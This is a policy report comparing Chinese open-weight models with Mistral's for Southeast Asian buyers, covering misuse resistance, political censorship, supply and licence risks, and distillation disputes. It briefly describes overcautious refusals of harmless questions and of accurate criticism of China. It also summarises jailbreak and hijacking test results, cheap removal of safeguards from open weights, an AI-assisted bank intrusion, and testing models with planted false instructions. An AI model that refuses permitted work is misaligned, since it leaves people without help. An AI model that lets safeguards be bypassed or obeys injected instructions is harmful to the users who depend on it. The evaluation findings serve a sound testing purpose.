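Chinese models' resistance to misuse is inconsistent. In *K2-Horizon*, they refused between 59% and 72% of 194 openly harmful requests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

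The Chinese developers also differ from one another. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested each of four models on roughly 9,400 Chinese-language questions, some reworded to get round refusals. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers in 23.6% of the clear cases. Qwen3.5-397B, the model AI Singapore used as a teacher for SEA-LION v4.5, gave far fewer, but it also seemed to refuse harmless questions more often.

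CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards. This applies to Mistral's models too. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Those banks would have been no safer if they had used Mistral for their own work.

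Evidence on unsafe code is thinner. In July 2025 the Chinese state research institute CAICT tested the coding safety of 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models and rated most of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look worse than they were. But the models are all now more than a year old, and the rating doesn't show whether a French model would have done better.

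Mistral's models are missing from nearly all of these tests. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American and other Chinese models, and *K2-Horizon* included no Mistral models. An August 2026 article in Just Security noted that the British institute had published tests only of American systems until this year. So buyers have no government result showing whether Large 4 is easier or harder to hijack than a Chinese model. The bank could find out by planting false instructions in some of its 300 test files before choosing.

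### Political slant

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese models already have some political discipline in their weights when developers release them, so installing a model locally doesn't remove it. This is unlikely to affect loan summaries, which seldom mention subjects like Taiwan. But it could affect a bank's questions about risk in the Chinese property market, or a ministry's public chatbot, which will get all kinds of questions.

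Mistral does badly on one of the few tests that include both its models and Chinese ones. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collects harmful claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets are spreading. Each week it asks 17 models to write social media content supporting 50 of these claims, using four different prompts per claim. A model fails if it repeats the claim or makes it worse.

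Every Mistral model failed in more than 87% of cases, and Ministral 14B had the worst result of all at 90.7%. DeepSeek's two models failed in about 62% and 67%. The Ministral models also invented harmful details in roughly two-thirds of their answers. In one example, the 8-billion-parameter version added to the original claim an accusation about weaponizing pathogens. Quelle and colleagues used another Mistral model to judge the answers, but its verdicts matched those of human judges 92.3% of the time, so a biased judge is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

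When Quelle and colleagues asked for posts about well-founded criticism of China, every Chinese model tested except GLM-5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than it did for similar harmless claims. A Chinese model might therefore refuse to help a Manila newspaper with an accurate story about Beijing, while a Mistral model will help with almost anything, including a false story. Editors can catch a false story more easily than they can make a model write a true one, so Mistral's permissiveness may be less of a problem for the newspaper. It could be worse for a chatbot that answers the public without an editor.

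*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. The table shows how many answers passed for some of these models.

| Model | In Chinese | In English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

Only two models, both from OpenAI, passed every question in both languages. Mistral Large 3 was also tested, so it must have failed at least one.

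Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass. No government in Southeast Asia has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and a chatbot that gave Singapore's official position could fail some of these questions. The scores show that the Chinese models follow Beijing's line on Taiwan, but not that they are unsuitable for a Singapore ministry. Officials in Hanoi or Manila would learn more from questions about the South China Sea.

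The language of the question can also affect the answer. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Ko found that the later Kimi K2.5 did worse in English than in Chinese, but only by one question out of ten. Neither CAISI nor Ko gives results for Thai, Malay or Vietnamese.

CAISI's first evaluation of a Chinese developer, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often and were far easier to hijack, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", which would apply to a French model too. The announcement is a reason to read CAISI's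 work with some care, but CAISI doesn't automatically mark Chinese models down, since it later credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking.

Further training may remove some of the slant. The American company CTGT trained a model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, one in each pair about China. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of them, while CTGT's described evidence that they existed.

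The result comes from a single pair of models, and Ko cites earlier research in which distillation did carry over the censorship in DeepSeek's R1. CTGT also copied only DeepSeek's answers, whereas a bank that fine-tunes Qwen starts with Qwen's weights, so it probably keeps more of Qwen's slant. Still, the result means a Chinese model's politics needn't be permanent.

American officials also worry about backdoors that could send users' data to China, though Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. A backdoor on an air-gapped network would have no outside connection to send data through.

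### Will the best weights stay public?

A bank that runs its own copy of a model still depends on its supplier for the next version. Earlier in 2026, for example, Webster reports that Alibaba sold access to the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 without publishing the weights, probably because closed models bring customers to its cloud. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest model, but it now wants a share of the revenue from other companies that host the model.

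Most users in Southeast Asia run small models, so they would hardly notice if Alibaba kept only its largest ones closed. AI Singapore, for example, could still build on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. But it used a model from the older 3.5 series as the teacher, perhaps because Alibaba had not published the best of the newer ones. If so, closing the largest models can limit the small ones that others train with them.

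*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence only after vetted security partners had examined it for two weeks. Finances are another weak point for open Chinese models. Meinhardt and colleagues are unsure whether the developers can turn wide adoption into lasting businesses, and the House committee writes that the leading developers are making heavy losses with state support.

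The Chinese government could also end open releases altogether. President Xi Jinping called in July for encouraging "open source and openness", but Webster points out that Xi also stressed security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control, and would step in if the security risks outweighed the economic and diplomatic benefits. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a decision could affect Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at once, so a bank that uses Alibaba's Qwen and keeps DeepSeek as its backup isn't protected. A Mistral model would work as a backup, as would one from Google or Nvidia.

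Mistral's record on open releases is no steadier than Alibaba's. It published the weights of Large 4 in October, but under stricter terms than Large 3. The more Mistral earns from hosted models, the more reason it has to withhold the weights of its best model, as Alibaba did. Mistral could also run out of money or change its strategy.

### The Mythos cut-off

In May 2026 Arthur Mensch told the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state" of American technology. He called it "irreparable" to let foreign models become part of the armed forces. A month later the US Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. European companies and governments had been seeking access so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything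 similar. Fortune's coverage suggests the restriction began around 13 June and the department cleared the model about two weeks later.

Mensch told Nolan that the episode was "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about". He advised owning the technology so that nobody could turn it off overnight. In July he wrote on LinkedIn that suppliers of closed models were forcing customers to let them keep data and gaining "immense leverage" over those customers' businesses. He also accused the suppliers of learning from customers' information and then competing with the most successful customers. Stan found some basis for the point about data, but no evidence that suppliers use the information to choose whom to compete with.

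The cut-off is a strong argument against relying on a closed model that someone else hosts, especially for work that can't stop for two weeks. It doesn't favour Mistral over Alibaba, because a bank running either Qwen or a Mistral model on its own machines would have lost nothing. Mistral's models, which Nolan describes as behind the best American systems and some Chinese ones, also could not have replaced Mythos for a security team that wanted it to find flaws.

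### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House committee says the method uses fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the outputs of American models, then trains Chinese models to reproduce the American models' abilities.

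Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The technique is common, and AI Singapore used it openly with models whose weights Alibaba had published. The dispute is about distilling closed models whose owners forbid customers to use the outputs to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the Chinese have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

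No American rule appears to forbid a bank in Singapore from using Qwen. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, but the listing doesn't stop a Singaporean from downloading its GLM models. The House committee's recommendations include finding out which models American organisations run, punishing illicit extraction and setting rules with allies. None of these is law yet. If Congress adopts them, they would probably affect Southeast Asian companies first through their American customers. A software exporter in Penang might have to tell a hospital in Texas that its product uses Qwen, and could lose the contract.

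The committee's strongest comparison is with Huawei. Small American telephone companies bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee thinks models would be even harder to find and replace, because companies rename and adapt them. That seems exaggerated for a buyer who knows which model it is running, since AI Singapore's changes of base model suggest that switching can be easy. The danger is greater for a company that bought a product without learning which model was inside.

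So far, the clearest restriction on Asian users has come from Chinese companies, in licences from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax that exclude South Korea. Southeast Asian companies could lose the right to use a Chinese model through a change of licence just as easily as through an American law.

### What Mistral itself depends on

Mistral still depends partly on the United States. Nolan writes that it relies in part on American chips and cloud computing and recently expanded its partnership with Microsoft. If the US government restricted Nvidia's sales to Europe, Mistral would have trouble training its next large model. A customer that uses Mistral's models through Microsoft's cloud depends on an American company every day. The bank that runs them on its own servers avoids that daily dependence but still has to buy Nvidia chips.

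Foreign shareholders such as ASML, Samsung and Andreessen Horowitz are a smaller problem. Minority shareholders can influence which markets a company pursues or push it to charge more, but they can't take back weights it has already published.

French and EU law could matter more. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and lets member states add controls for public security. Its control lists generally exclude publicly available software, so the regulation is more likely to affect a custom model for a defence laboratory like DSO than a download of Large 4. France is friendly to Singapore, but Washington was too when it cut off Mythos.

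The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which gives buyers some information. This is only a slight advantage for Mistral, because the requirement also covers Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU.

Mensch responds that customers who hold the weights and can run them don't need to trust the supplier's government, even when the supplier is Mistral. He also presents Mistral as a global company rather than Europe's champion, and much of its revenue comes from outside Europe.

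### Wanting more than one supplier

Washington and Beijing both want Southeast Asia to build on their technology. At the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke in July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promised to provide AI as an "international public good". Lim and Wen report that many analysts see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, AI and critical minerals.

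Chan expects many governments in the region to avoid committing to either side. She writes that they and local companies are already combining technology from several countries, and that dependence becomes dangerous when a buyer can't replace a supplier quickly and affordably. Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia and AI adoption* describes the same search for autonomy but questions whether it can succeed. DSTA, HTX and AI Singapore already fit Chan's description, since none is tied to a single supplier.

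Being European helps Mistral most in defence, policing and other public work, where officials may rule out Chinese models and have now seen Washington cut off an American one. A capable French supplier is worth having there even if its model is somewhat worse or more expensive. A ministry that wants good relations with both China and the United States may also find a French contract easier to explain. But an agency trying not to depend on anyone will also want to be able to replace Mistral, so it is unlikely to give Mistral all its work.

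Chan also lists price and language among the region's main concerns, and for many agencies and small firms these come before politics. She argues that price differences matter more to them than small differences in test scores, and that a cheap model is still useless if it handles Khmer or Burmese badly. This favors the cheapest model that works in the local language, which will often be a small Qwen or a SEA-LION derivative.

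Such buyers can also protect themselves without paying Mistral. Running the bank's 300 test files through a second model costs about $3.40 at Large 4's hosted prices, and analysts would also need time to read the summaries. A company in Surabaya that sorts customer messages with Qwen could download Google's Gemma, test it once a year and switch if Alibaba changed its terms.
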